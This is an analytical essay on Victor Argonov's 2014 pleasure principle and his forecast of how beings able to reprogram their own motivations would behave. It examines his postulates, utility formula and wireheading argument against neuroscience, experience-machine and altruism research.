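# Victor Argonov's pleasure principle and the future of minds that can rewrite their motivations

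## What does Argonov mean by the pleasure principle?

Victor Argonov is a Russian physicist who has also written about human motivation and the distant future. *Argonov, Viktor Yur'evich*, a page on the Russian mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru, lists four of his scientific articles from 2004 to 2013, all about the physics of atoms, mostly in laser light. In August 2014, when he worked at the Pacific Oceanological Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, he published *The Pleasure Principle as a Tool for Scientific Forecasting of Human Self-Evolution* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal. Argonov (2014) proposed that whenever any conscious creature acts deliberately, it acts to gain pleasure, or at least to avoid suffering. He calls this law the pleasure principle. He argued that, if it holds, one could use it to forecast how people will change themselves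 once they can redesign their own motivations.

Argonov traces the pleasure principle to Aristippus of Cyrene, a student of Socrates, and follows it through Epicurus to the British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Philosophers call it psychological hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, its most significant form is motivational hedonism, the claim that "only pleasure or pain motivates us". Someone can accept this claim about motivation without thinking that pleasure is the only good thing in life, and Argonov does not address that ethical question. He defends a version called physiological hedonism, which adds that the pleasure that motivates a creature has a purely physical basis.

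Argonov wants a law of motivation so that he can forecast the distant future. Most forecasts extend existing trends, and he grants that this works well in fields from demography to computer science, but only for the near future. Over centuries or millennia, he thinks, a forecast would have to start from whatever drives individuals. He calls such methods "microscopic", in contrast to the "macroscopic" extrapolation of trends, and he calls the science that would result hedodynamics. He hopes it would cover other rational beings in the universe too, but he says outright that he does not claim to prove the principle itself. He wants scientists to treat it as a hypothesis, and for that he sets three conditions: it must not be true merely by definition, it must concern things that an observer can measure, and it must predict something that existing theories do not.

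### Pleasure, comfort and utility

Five quantities carry the argument.

- **Pleasure (p)** is how satisfied a creature feels with its present state of consciousness, whatever brought that state about. Negative values are suffering.
- **Comfort (q)** is a hypothetical physical quantity in the brain. Argonov supposes that it corresponds to pleasure and that it determines deliberate behaviour. When he wrote, nobody had identified it.
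- **Planning time (T)** is how far ahead a creature can predict its comfort and plan its actions.
- **Lifespan (Tmax)** is the largest value that T can take, because death ends the comfort there is to plan for.
- **Utility (Q)** is planning time multiplied by the average comfort the creature expects during it.

Multiplying an average by a length of time gives a sum over that time, so utility is also the integral of comfort from now (t = 0) to the planning horizon:

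$$Q = T\,\bar{q} = \int_0^T q(t)\,dt$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a creature can choose between ten years at an average comfort of 2 and thirty years at an average of 1. Q is 20 for the short life and 30 for the long one, so a creature that maximises Q chooses the long one. If it cannot change the duration T, only the average matters. If it can, whether the average is positive or negative becomes very important. In *Artificial Programming of Human Needs*, an earlier article that uses the same framework, Argonov (2008) concluded that such a creature will prolong a state it expects to be pleasant and shorten one it expects to be unpleasant.

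The formula requires a comfort scale with a real zero, a physical point at which suffering stops and pleasure starts, and meaningful distances on either side. Ranking states from worse to better is not enough. The zero matters because adding a constant c to every value of q increases Q by c times T. This doesn't affect a choice between two futures of equal length, but it can reverse a choice between a short future and a long one. The formula also has no discount for delay, so a pleasant hour in forty years counts as much as the same pleasant hour this evening.

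Argonov adds in a note that time can seem to pass at a different rate in sleep, in intense activity or under drugs. He would therefore let comfort correspond to pleasure multiplied by the rate of subjective time, so that an hour that feels like two counts double. He ignores the difference in the rest of the paper.

### Is the principle true by definition?

The standard objection to principles of this sort is that they are empty. If pleasure just means whatever an animal strives for, then "animals always strive for pleasure" is true by definition, and no animal's behaviour could disprove it. Argonov takes this objection from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and accepts it. His example of the error is the Soviet physiologist Pavel Simonov, who defined a positive emotion as one that the animal wants to strengthen, prolong and repeat, and a negative emotion as one that it tries to weaken, interrupt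 and prevent. These definitions give psychologists words for describing behaviour but don't help them predict it. In 2008 Argonov had quoted Simonov's formula with approval and had himself defined discomfort as a state that the organism seeks to interrupt, so his 2014 criticism also applies to his own earlier definition. Russell himself, in *The Analysis of Mind*, described discomfort as a property of sensations that cause movements likely to end them, which is close to the kind of definition Argonov rejects.

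Argonov avoids the empty version of the principle by separating three things it treats as one: the feeling of pleasure, the brain state that produces the feeling, and the behaviour that sustains the brain state. Whether the three occur together is then a question of fact. Researchers could look for the brain state that accompanies reports of pleasure, record it while people make choices, and see whether the choices follow it, which they might not.

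The separation is incomplete because Argonov identifies comfort partly by its role, as the quantity that determines deliberate behaviour. "Behaviour follows whatever determines behaviour" would be as empty as the sentence Russell objected to. The principle gets its content from two further claims. The first is that there is a single such quantity, though a brain might easily contain several with none of them dominant. The second is that this quantity tracks felt pleasure. Argonov gives each claim its own postulate, and each could turn out false.

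Showing that the principle is not empty also answers only half of Russell's objections to psychological hedonism. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell (1954) agreed that people get pleasure from achieving whatever they desire, but he held that the pleasure usually comes from the desire, whereas hedonists hold that the desire comes from the pleasure. A hungry man, for example, desires food, while a well-fed gourmet desires the pleasure of eating it, and Russell thought the gourmet was the sophisticated exception. He accepted that people's desires determine their behaviour but denied that those desires are always for their own pleasure. Argonov's distinctions make the principle a claim that could be wrong, which is all he asks for at this stage, but they do not answer Russell's objection that it is wrong.

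### The postulates

Argonov starts from two assumptions, which he calls meta-postulates. The first is that pleasure has a neural correlate, a physical state or process that corresponds exactly to how much pleasure the creature feels, so an observer could measure pleasure in the brain. The second is that an observer could also tell from the brain whether a behaviour was deliberate or unconscious. This is needed because the principle covers only deliberate behaviour, and without an independent way to identify it, a defender could dismiss every apparent counterexample as a reflex. Both assumptions follow from materialism, which Argonov defines as the doctrine that matter contains complete information about consciousness. He concedes that materialism is hard to verify and that the principle is untestable if the meta-postulates are false. In his view, most research on pleasure already relies on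 them, and in many experiments the participants' own reports are enough to connect a feeling with a brain state.

Argonov's Postulate 1 is that a single physiological quantity, comfort, determines all the deliberate actions of a conscious organism. He holds that comfort-seeking is a motivation behind all other motivations, and that no modification of a creature's brain could reprogram it, though particular likes and dislikes can change without limit. His forecast for beings who can alter almost everything else about themselves depends on this motivation staying fixed.

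Argonov leaves open whether creatures try to make their present comfort as high as possible or only try to keep it from being negative. Someone who is mildly content in an armchair but would enjoy a walk much more will get up if they maximise comfort, but will stay put if they only avoid discomfort. For the second possibility, Argonov cites Voltaire's remark that the best is the enemy of the good. He wants experiments to decide between the two.

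He matches them to two stages in Sigmund Freud's thought, maximising to Freud's standard pleasure principle and mere avoidance to his early "unpleasure principle" of 1899. But Freud (1922), in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, the English translation of the work Argonov relies on, covered both when he described mental processes as ending "with avoidance of 'pain' or with production of pleasure". A few pages later, Freud denied that the principle is supreme. If it were, he reasoned, the great majority of our mental processes would bring pleasure or lead to it, and ordinary experience contradicts that. He accepted only a strong tendency, which other forces oppose, so his claim is considerably weaker than Argonov's.

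**Postulate 2** is that comfort is the neural correlate of pleasure, so negative comfort corresponds to suffering and positive comfort to pleasure in the ordinary sense. Argonov states this postulate separately because Postulate 1 could be true without it. A single quantity might control all of an animal's deliberate behaviour without matching how good the animal feels.

According to **Postulate 3**, comfort has a similar physical nature in all possible conscious creatures. Argonov admits that this looks too strong, and he offers a short argument from materialism. Suppose that pleasure depended on dopamine concentration in one animal and opioid concentration in another, with no common physical scale for the two. The animals would still have similar feelings, but nothing physical would correspond to that similarity, which materialism rules out. The argument is probably incomplete, because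 a materialist can reply that the two brains share a pattern of organisation, and that this pattern is the physical similarity even though the chemicals differ. Argonov needs a common physical scale because without one, a discovery about human pleasure would reveal little about the pleasure of other creatures.

According to **Postulate 4**, intellect treats the greatest possible utility as its dominant goal. The utility a creature expects also affects how comfortable it is now, so good prospects feel pleasant and bad ones unpleasant.

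1. The dog is in a neutral mood, with comfort at zero. It sees food, expects positive comfort, and at once begins to feel pleasure.
2. It then notices a man with a rod guarding the food. The man might attack, so average expected comfort turns negative, and expected utility with it.
3. The dog's brain responds with fear. Fear is itself unpleasant, so present comfort also falls below zero.
4. The dog runs away, and the fear disappears.

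The dog only has to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, without weighing a future beating against a present meal. Because the feeling came from a forecast, getting rid of it protects the dog's future. In Argonov's terms, comfort is the cause of activity and utility is its goal. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica*, had warned against confusing pleasure as the cause of a desire with pleasure as its object. Argonov distinguishes the two but claims that pleasure is both.

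The postulate requires only a positive correlation between present feeling and future utility, and doesn't specify how strong it must be. If the dog's fear were too weak, the dog would go for the food and take the beating, while still following its comfort from moment to moment. Postulate 4 also reads most naturally if creatures maximise comfort, but Postulate 1 leaves open whether they do that or merely avoid negative comfort. A creature that merely avoids negative comfort would have little reason to pursue the greatest possible utility once its prospects were decent, unless falling short of the maximum somehow made it uncomfortable.

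Argonov calls his principle equivalent to Freud's reality principle, and they are alike in that both have the organism put off satisfaction, and endure some "pain", for the sake of pleasure later. But Freud attributed this to an instinct of self-preservation, which he took as given. Argonov thinks the wish to survive needs no such instinct. Humans can plan over a span comparable to a whole life, so anyone who expects positive comfort on average has a reason to stay alive even without fearing death. He argues that this reason would remain if propaganda or brain surgery suppressed the fear. He even concludes that nobody could make a person give up their life for a great idea without suppressing that person's comfort or intellect.

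### Why the principle adds nothing to biology

None of the postulates specifies what creatures enjoy. In the wild, natural selection determines this. Argonov pointed out in 2008 that an animal that took pleasure in pain or feared its food would not survive. Existing animals therefore mostly enjoy what has helped their species persist.

Argonov sketches how this might have developed. The simplest organisms have one fixed motivation and no planning time. A bacterium surrounded by nutrients wanders at random, and when the nutrients run out it moves in a constant direction until it finds more. He treats this only as a physiological analogue of the pleasure principle and does not claim that bacteria feel anything. Animals with complex nervous systems have many motivations besides food, such as avoiding danger, building nests and mating, and they feel pleasure and displeasure at things that don't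 immediately affect nutrition. He guesses that mutations may have given some of their cells a need for new substances, or that other processes in the brain may deprive certain neurons of nutrients to make them act, but he says the exact mechanism is unknown.

Argonov says that hedodynamics can contribute "almost nothing" to the study of such animals. For a bacterium, "comfort" is just another word for the supply of nutrients. Comfort may well drive each action of a dog or an ape, but selection has already determined which actions bring comfort, so a biologist can predict the behaviour from selection alone.

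Once a species can reset the connections itself, natural selection no longer determines what it finds pleasant, and forecasters can no longer infer a creature's goals from its evolutionary history. If Postulate 1 is right, the pursuit of comfort is the only part of its motivation that the creature cannot edit, and Argonov expects it to use its new freedom to obtain as much utility as it can.

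## What does he predict for beings who can rewrite their motivations?

Argonov bases his forecast on artificial programming of motivations, which means deliberately setting which things a being finds pleasant or unpleasant. People already do a weak version of this with education, propaganda, advertising and drugs. Argonov points out that these methods are limited, since people cannot deliberately change their taste in art or sex, and there is no effective way to get them to do hard work without paying or threatening them. Brain surgery can change preferences more directly, but early attempts were crude. In 1938 Klüver and Bucy removed the amygdala and hippocampus from both sides of rhesus monkeys' brains. The monkeys stopped fearing snakes, but they also developed general brain disorders.

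Argonov expects a gentler and more precise tool, a wearable machine that observes what its owner does and stimulates pleasure in chosen situations. Someone might set it to give them pleasure whenever they exercise or study for a university exam. In 2014 he saw two obstacles, both of which he considered temporary. Electronic devices could recognise only the simplest patterns of behaviour, and nobody knew how to stimulate pleasure with complete safety.

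In 2008 Argonov had described a harder version of the recognition problem. A device could fairly easily learn to recognise the taste of healthy food, but to reward scientific work it would have to detect that its owner had made a discovery. If it read the owner's thoughts instead, the owner could get the reward by imagining a discovery. Argonov called such difficulties merely technical, but this one matters for his argument because someone who can get the pleasure by daydreaming no longer has a reason to do the work.

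### Longer life and higher comfort

Argonov predicts that once people have such tools, rational people will generally use them to live longer and raise their average comfort. To lengthen their lives, they will make their bodies more reliable, remove dangerous motivations and add useful ones. To raise their comfort, they will both stimulate pleasure within the range the brain already allows and rebuild the brain to extend that range. His prediction doesn't require everyone to do this. He thinks that in either a free society or a dictatorship, at least some people would have enough power to follow the best strategy, even if they forced worse motivations on everyone else.

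Argonov expects these beings to maximise utility, the lifetime total of pleasure, rather than seek the most intense pleasure they can get. This total depends on both the intensity of the pleasure and how long it lasts. In an invented example, a life of 5 years at comfort 10 gives a utility of 50, while a life of 80 years at comfort 8 gives 640.

For small changes, the gain in utility is

$$dQ = \bar{q}\,dT + T\,d\bar{q}$$

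so an extra year is worth the average comfort, and an extra point of comfort is worth the number of years over which it lasts. For someone with 80 years at comfort 8, a year adds 8 and a point of comfort adds 80. That person should care more about a better brain than about one more birthday. But they should refuse a treatment that raises comfort from 8 to 10 if it leaves them fewer than 64 years, because 64 years at 10 is the same 640 they already had. If comfort cannot go above 10, someone who has reached 10 can increase the total only by living longer.

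### Does pleasure have a ceiling?

According to Argonov, whether such a ceiling exists depends on what kind of physical quantity comfort is. Comfort might depend on a total, such as the mass or energy of some system in the brain, or the amount of opioids in it. In this case, which he calls the extensive scenario, a being could raise its comfort almost without limit by adding material to itself. Those who gathered more resources would become happier, so he expects conflicts more violent than today's over money or natural resources. The population would shrink while the remaining individuals grew, unless people found a way to merge their consciousnesses without destroying each other. In the far future, a few enormous beings might divide all the available matter and energy in the universe among themselves.

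Comfort may instead depend on a concentration, density or rate, such as the concentration of opioids or the number of computations per second in a given volume. Doubling the size of a brain does not double the concentration of anything inside it, and physics presumably limits concentrations and rates. In this intensive scenario, people first raise their comfort until a further increase is impossible or would shorten their lives too much, and then try only to live longer. Argonov expects them to be fairly peaceful, because extra resources would not lengthen life in proportion and fighting might shorten it. They would need no special entertainment, and would probably program themselves to enjoy work in medicine, security and energy production.

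Competition for energy could undermine the peaceful half of Argonov's forecast. In 2008 he himself noted that energy would remain a rational ground for conflict, and that every usable source in the universe will eventually run out. For beings who have already beaten ageing and disease, the length of life might then depend largely on how much energy they have stored. They would again have a reason to compete for resources, even though they could not become any more comfortable.

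He has a better case for expecting caution. Someone with 1,000 years at comfort 10 ahead of them loses 100 units of expected utility by taking a 1 per cent risk of death, while someone with 40 such years loses 4. Some evidence suggests a similar effect in ordinary life. In *Happiness as a driver of risk-avoiding behavior*, Goudie, Mukherjee and colleagues (2012) derived from expected-utility theory that happier people should be less attracted to risk, and found that seatbelt use among 300,000 Americans strongly fitted this prediction. The published version adds data on road accidents that point the same way. The results support the idea that a pleasant life gives people a reason to protect it. But these people had ordinary emotions and could still feel afraid in a car, so the results don't show what people would do if their feelings had stopped responding to danger.

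### The reply to wireheading

Argonov thought it unnecessary to ban wireheading, which means obtaining pleasure by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it. Some of the writers he discussed in 2008 wanted a ban or advised people never to try it. The usual fear is that people will behave like a laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and ignores its food. Argonov's reason for rejecting a ban was that anyone who maximises utility has to consider how long the pleasure will last.

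If the stimulation leaves a person euphoric and helpless, they must regularly return to a less comfortable state to eat, sleep and keep themselves safe. Argonov compares this to ordinary drug addiction and considers it irrational because it lowers comfort for part of the time and endangers life. It seems even less rational if the person could program themselves to get the same feelings from useful work. He concludes that only stimulation that is harmless, easy to obtain and compatible with other activities could become widespread.

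Argonov's objection to wireheading assumes that a helpless person is likely to die sooner. If reliable machines fed and guarded the wirehead for 80 years at comfort 10, utility would be 800, more than the 640 of an equally long active life at comfort 8. Argonov could answer that somebody has to maintain the machines, and that depending on them is risky over a very long life. He did write that, other things being equal, it is more rational to enjoy activities whose results depend only on oneself. But good enough engineering would then remove his objection. He also assumes that people consider their whole future when they choose. Someone who has already switched on the current may choose according to present comfort, as Postulate 1 would lead one to expect.

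Argonov thought constant artificial stimulation might catch on, which keeps a person's comfort high regardless of what they do or what happens to them. In the distant future, he suggested, this might be done without electrodes, by genetically disabling the mechanisms of discomfort. People with this constant stimulation would be immune to drug addiction and would have no conflict between the pleasant and the useful.

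Even so, he did not think constant stimulation was the best choice, because the person would lose something like a sense organ. Pain reveals damage, and an ordinary person who realises that a plan is dangerous feels uncomfortable before anything has gone wrong. Under constant stimulation, the person would recognise the danger only intellectually. He therefore recommended comfort that is high on average but varies, with pleasant feelings for whatever promotes survival and less pleasant ones for whatever doesn't. He advised people against rewarding themselves only for hard tasks, since that would lower their average comfort. He expected some people to choose constant stimulation anyway, and thought it might even dominate for a time if the more flexible methods proved technically harder.

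Either way, he predicted that most human activity would be aimed at staying alive. The entertainment industry would disappear, apart from research into better ways of producing comfort, and art whose only purpose is to arouse feelings might lose its audience. Science and technology would become more important because people would need them to defeat ageing and, much later, to survive the death of the Sun.

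### Who chooses the motivations?

These predictions assume that people program themselves. Argonov called this the liberal model and contrasted it with a totalitarian model, in which the state programs all or most people by force or before birth.

The liberal model lets people experiment on themselves, so society gradually learns which motivations work well. Some people will choose badly, or choose motivations that endanger others, and he expected the law to ban the most dangerous ones. A totalitarian state could exclude foolish choices from the start and organise large projects more easily, but its rulers might have any goals at all. They could create slaves who enjoy obedience, and a leader with strange enough convictions could program people only to suffer. He also worried that research into greater pleasure might make greater suffering possible, and thought this danger serious enough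 to question whether the whole technology was ethically justified.

Argonov expects the worst regimes to fail because states compete with each other. A state needs science and technology to survive among rivals, so one that sacrifices them for ethnic purity or the dominance of a religion will tend to lose. A state that aims only at its own survival might still treat its people badly. Argonov compares such a state to a honeybee colony, where chemical signals from the queen keep the workers useful and the workers live very short lives. He thinks humans differ from bees because they can understand that the arrangement is bad for them. Citizens programmed to enjoy harmful work would still want longer lives, and would become disloyal. The government could hide the alternatives from them, make disloyal thoughts painful or damage their ability to think critically, but this would take effort and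 slow down research. The states most likely to last would therefore be those whose programming doesn't conflict too much with their citizens' utility.

That argument probably rules out less than he hopes. Competition favours states that survive, and their citizens benefit only to the extent that the state needs them to be clever and content. A government could leave a small class of scientists free to think and dull everyone else's minds, particularly if machines did most of the work. Argonov criticised Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* for leaving out automation, but he did not consider that automation makes an unhappy population less of a handicap for the state.

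Even this check disappears under a single world government, which Argonov admitted could suppress discontent much more easily. He relied instead on the self-interest of the rulers, who would want long lives and would need scientific progress to get them. This gives them no reason to share the medicine they would have reason to fund.

### What moves someone whose comfort never changes?

Constant artificial stimulation also raises a problem within the theory. In 2008 Argonov wrote that a person under it would be happy and "interested in survival", and would do any safe and socially useful work without laziness. In 2014 he wrote that some people might try permanent pleasure stimulation and would therefore "have no motivations for any activity". He referred readers to the 2008 article for the likely solution but did not mention the conflict. He may have meant only the crude kind of stimulation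 that leaves people helpless, but the reason he gave, that the pleasure is permanent, applies equally to the refined kind.

His postulates support the 2014 statement. Under Postulate 1, only present comfort determines deliberate action. Someone whose comfort is fixed at 10 might see a lorry coming. Their comfort will be 10 if they step aside, and also 10 if they stand still, until the lorry hits them. A creature that maximises its present comfort has no reason to prefer either action, and neither does one that only avoids discomfort, since it feels none. Stepping aside has far more utility because it preserves decades of pleasure. But a forecast of utility moves a creature by changing how it feels now, as the dog's forecast of a beating produced fear. Constant stimulation prevents that change, so the person still has the goal but nothing moves them to pursue it.

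Postulate 4 has intellect treat the greatest possible utility as its dominant goal, but a calculation of utility cannot move a person by itself if Postulate 1 is true, because Postulate 1 requires a difference in comfort behind every deliberate action. If it could, the happy worker of 2008 would be unnecessary. The 2008 article left more room for reason to act alone, because in it Argonov claimed only that emotions fully or largely remove the conflict between present comfort and utility. The stricter wording of 2014 rules this out. Loosening it again would weaken the forecast, because if reason can move people without the help of comfort, it might also move them towards goals other than utility.

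A real case gives a rough idea of how well someone can manage with much less discomfort than usual. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish patient who, at 66, needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally painful. She had two genetic changes that appear to weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances. She was happy, optimistic and active, scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and reported that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But she had also cut and burned herself many times without pain, often smelling her burning flesh before she noticed an injury, and her hip joint had degenerated severely without hurting.

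She had motives and led a full life, so a person can lose most pain and anxiety without becoming inert. Her burns support Argonov's warning about the missing sense organ, because she could reason well about a hot stove but the information reached her late. Her case doesn't settle whether reason can act alone, because her comfort still varied. Morphine gave her severe nausea, and hot chilli peppers left a "pleasant glow" in her mouth.

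Argonov's remedy, comfort that stays high but varies, works if creatures maximise comfort. Someone who feels 10 when safe and 8 when in danger will move towards safety and never suffer. The remedy fails if creatures only avoid negative comfort, a possibility that Postulate 1 leaves open, because someone at 8 would then have no motive to reach 10. Their programming would have to let them suffer sometimes to keep them out of danger.

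Most of Argonov's forecast fails if beings only avoid suffering rather than maximise utility. Such beings would use the new technology to abolish suffering and then stop. They would have no reason to prolong their lives unless the thought of death distressed them, and removing that distress would be easier than defeating ageing. In his table of evolutionary stages, Argonov lists mere avoidance only for the simplest organisms and has posthumans maximise utility, but he doesn't argue against the possibility that posthumans would only avoid suffering.

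Observed everyday behaviour fits neither possibility neatly. *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016) used a smartphone app to track the activities and moods of more than 28,000 people for an average of 27 days. People tended to choose mood-lifting activities when they felt bad and useful but unpleasant ones when they felt good. A creature that only avoids suffering would have had little reason to start the unpleasant activities while it felt good, and one that maximises its present comfort would have put them off unless the thought of leaving them undone was already worse than doing them.

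## Do conscious beings really act only for pleasure?

Argonov's forecast requires a single quantity in the brain that both controls deliberate behaviour and corresponds to how good a creature feels. If one thing controls behaviour and another produces pleasure, people who can rewrite their motivations might end up pursuing things they don't enjoy, as experiments suggest rats and drug users can do.

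### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They judge whether a rat likes a taste by its facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in brain regions involved in reward. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they showed the normal signs of liking sugar solution when researchers put it in their mouths.

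Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, produced something like the opposite condition by getting rats to seek out a metal rod that gave them electric shocks. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that stimulating one type of neuron, those with D1 dopamine receptors, was enough to produce the effect. They made these neurons sensitive to light and set a laser to stimulate them whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. The stimulated rats took 14 or 15 shocks every day, while control rats took about three on the first day and fewer than one on the third. The stimulated rats also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and worked twice as hard to hear a sound they associated with it as to hear one from their home cage.

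The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks for the pleasure of the laser, as a hedonist might suppose. Some of them never worked for the laser alone, yet still took about 14 shocks a day. Any rat could have had the laser without the shocks by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. A dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shocks attracted the stimulated rats no more than it attracted the controls. The shocks probably still hurt, because the rats often flinched, and they began to avoid the rod almost as soon as the researchers left the laser off. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have wanted the rod and not the shocks themselves. Either way, the rats kept returning to something painful without any sign of a pleasure that would explain it.

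Argonov cites the earlier research on wanting and liking, and concludes that dopamine is probably related to the estimated value of future pleasure, and that opioids are closer to pleasure itself. In his terms, a rise in dopamine would mean a rise in expected utility, and the rats at the rod would be making a bad forecast. But a bad forecast should improve with experience, and these rats kept going back after about 40 shocks. Robinson and Berridge report something similar in human addicts, who can feel intense urges to take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy much.

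They also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Argonov could answer that this preference was unconscious, and that his principle covers only deliberate behaviour. That is a reasonable answer for a slight bias between two buttons, but it is much less plausible for someone who spends a day planning how to get a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

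These findings mainly cast doubt on Postulate 2, that comfort corresponds to pleasure. A single quantity might still control all deliberate behaviour, as Postulate 1 requires, but it would be closer to wanting than to pleasure. Beings who maximised it might spend their long lives craving.

In their latest review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) respond to critics who think that dopamine matters little in opioid addiction. The critics cite brain scans of long-term heroin users that detected no dopamine release after a dose, even though the heroin made the users euphoric. Robinson and Berridge reply that the users were taking methadone, that the scans detect only large changes, and that other studies did find dopamine release after morphine and a related drug. This dispute about what causes addiction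 does not help Argonov's case, because euphoria without dopamine would be further evidence that pleasure and dopamine are separate.

Some researchers think that wanting and liking rarely separate in ordinary life. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine systems. Depression may be an exception without such interference. In the taste test reported in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, people with major depression at first wanted the food less than other participants did, but did not expect to like it less. Exceptions caused by interference still matter for Argonov's forecast, which is about people who interfere with their own brains all the time. A device meant to make exercise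 pleasant might only make its owner crave exercise, and the owner would behave much as if they enjoyed it.

Argonov's premise has some experimental support. In *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) asked people to rate how pleasant it felt to read various decisions about political and social problems, and later had them choose between the decisions. People mostly chose what they had rated as pleasant. Those told to choose the most rational option also picked pleasant ones, though less pleasant than the spontaneous choices. But Russell's objection applies, because someone who already favours a policy will probably enjoy reading about it. The results show that pleasure and choice go together, but not that people choose for the sake of pleasure.

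### Would people choose a machine that gave them more pleasure?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and make it feel completely real. Philosophers usually cite the example to argue that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well. It is also relevant to motivation, because someone who wants only pleasure should plug into the machine.

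Most people say they wouldn't plug into Nozick's experience machine. In a study by Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year university students preferred reality. Not all of their reasons were objections to hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent thought it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years, as people do in this version, and a hedonist would accept that reason.

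People may also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling people that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, he also told participants that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose reality. This often-quoted result may not reflect status quo bias, since most people would avoid prison even without it.

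In a fairer test, Weijers asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had enjoyed that half more. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's version. This suggests that much of the original refusal had little to do with valuing reality. But nearly half still chose the less pleasant life for the stranger. The students were also judging what was best for someone else, so their answers are only indirect evidence about their own motives.

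Status quo bias weakens Nozick's argument about what is good for people more than it helps the pleasure principle, because people who turn down a happier life out of dislike for change are still turning it down. Argonov could reply that the idea of plugging in makes them uneasy now, and that they refuse in order to end the unease. This would be consistent with Postulate 1, under which present comfort controls action. But these people would be giving up an enormous amount of utility to avoid a moment's discomfort, and Argonov's forecast depends on people choosing the greater utility.

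In another survey, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that improves how people feel without cutting them off from the world, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Argonov's wearable devices would work more like the pill, so people might accept them much more readily than the machine.

### Do altruists act for their own satisfaction?

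People who sacrifice their own interests to help others seem to contradict the pleasure principle. The psychologist Daniel Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, argues that sympathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. If he is right, psychological hedonism is false, even if helping usually feels good.

In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by researchers who ran some of the experiments, explains how Batson and his colleagues tested this. They led participants to feel either much or little sympathy for a person in need, and varied whether helping was the best way for participants to get something for themselves. If people help only because watching someone suffer upsets them, they should leave when leaving is an easy way to stop watching. But participants who felt strong sympathy tended to help even when they could easily leave.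 In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) judged that the results of such tests gave "impressive support" to the idea that sympathy produces real altruism.

A hedonist can reply that people who were free to leave the room may still have helped because they expected to feel guilty if they left. Experimenters can design a new test to rule out guilt, but a hedonist can then suggest another hidden benefit. The experiments therefore count strongly against the simple theory that people help to stop feeling upset, and less strongly against hedonism in general.

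In 2008 Argonov gave a broader reply. He wrote that knowing other people's comfort has risen can raise a person's own comfort, so altruists can make sacrifices and remain satisfied. He added that he was claiming only that a rational person tries to act in a way that leaves them satisfied with their actions and the consequences.

This reply comes close to the empty principle that Argonov later set out to avoid. If the only evidence that donors were satisfied is that they chose to donate, no sacrifice could count against his view. The reply has content only if researchers can measure donors' comfort separately from their choice and sometimes find it low. Even measured satisfaction wouldn't show that donors acted for pleasure, since people who wanted to help would be pleased to have done so. Researchers would have to offer people the same satisfaction without helping and see whether they still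 chose to help.

Suppose a parent must choose between two futures. In one, their child lives, but the parent will wrongly believe that the child is dead and will spend 30 years at an average comfort of −2. In the other, the child dies, but the parent will wrongly believe that the child is happy and will spend those years at an average of 6. Utility is −60 in the first future and 180 in the second, so Postulate 4 implies that the parent should let the child die. Many parents would surely save the child. Argonov could say that they find the thought of the child's death unbearable at the moment of choosing. That would again protect Postulate 1, but he would have to admit that an intelligent person who understands the options can knowingly choose the lower utility.

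Sacrificing one's own life is a similar problem, because the dead feel no satisfaction. In 2008 Argonov allowed that someone might rationally give up their life if living on would mean physical or spiritual suffering. That could explain a soldier who would rather die than live with having abandoned his friends. But if the soldier could delete his guilt in advance, the pleasure principle predicts that he would do so and save himself. If he refused, he would apparently care about his friends for their own sake.

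### Must pleasure be the same in every creature?

Postulate 3 extends Argonov's claims from humans to all conscious creatures. He derives it from materialism, arguing that if two animals feel similar pleasure, they must also have something physical in common, which he takes to be a shared quantity.

The similarity could instead lie in how the two brains are organised. A pendulum clock and a digital watch can both show three o'clock. Someone with complete physical knowledge of each could work out the time it shows, but no single quantity, such as a voltage or an angle, gives the time in both. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Similarly, two very different brains might produce the same feeling of pleasure because their parts interact in the same way.

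Argonov could object that people decide what counts as showing three o'clock, whereas a pain hurts whether or not anyone interprets it. Two beings with the same feeling may therefore need a deeper physical similarity than two clocks showing the same time. This position is serious, but it needs further argument because it doesn't follow from materialism as he defines it.

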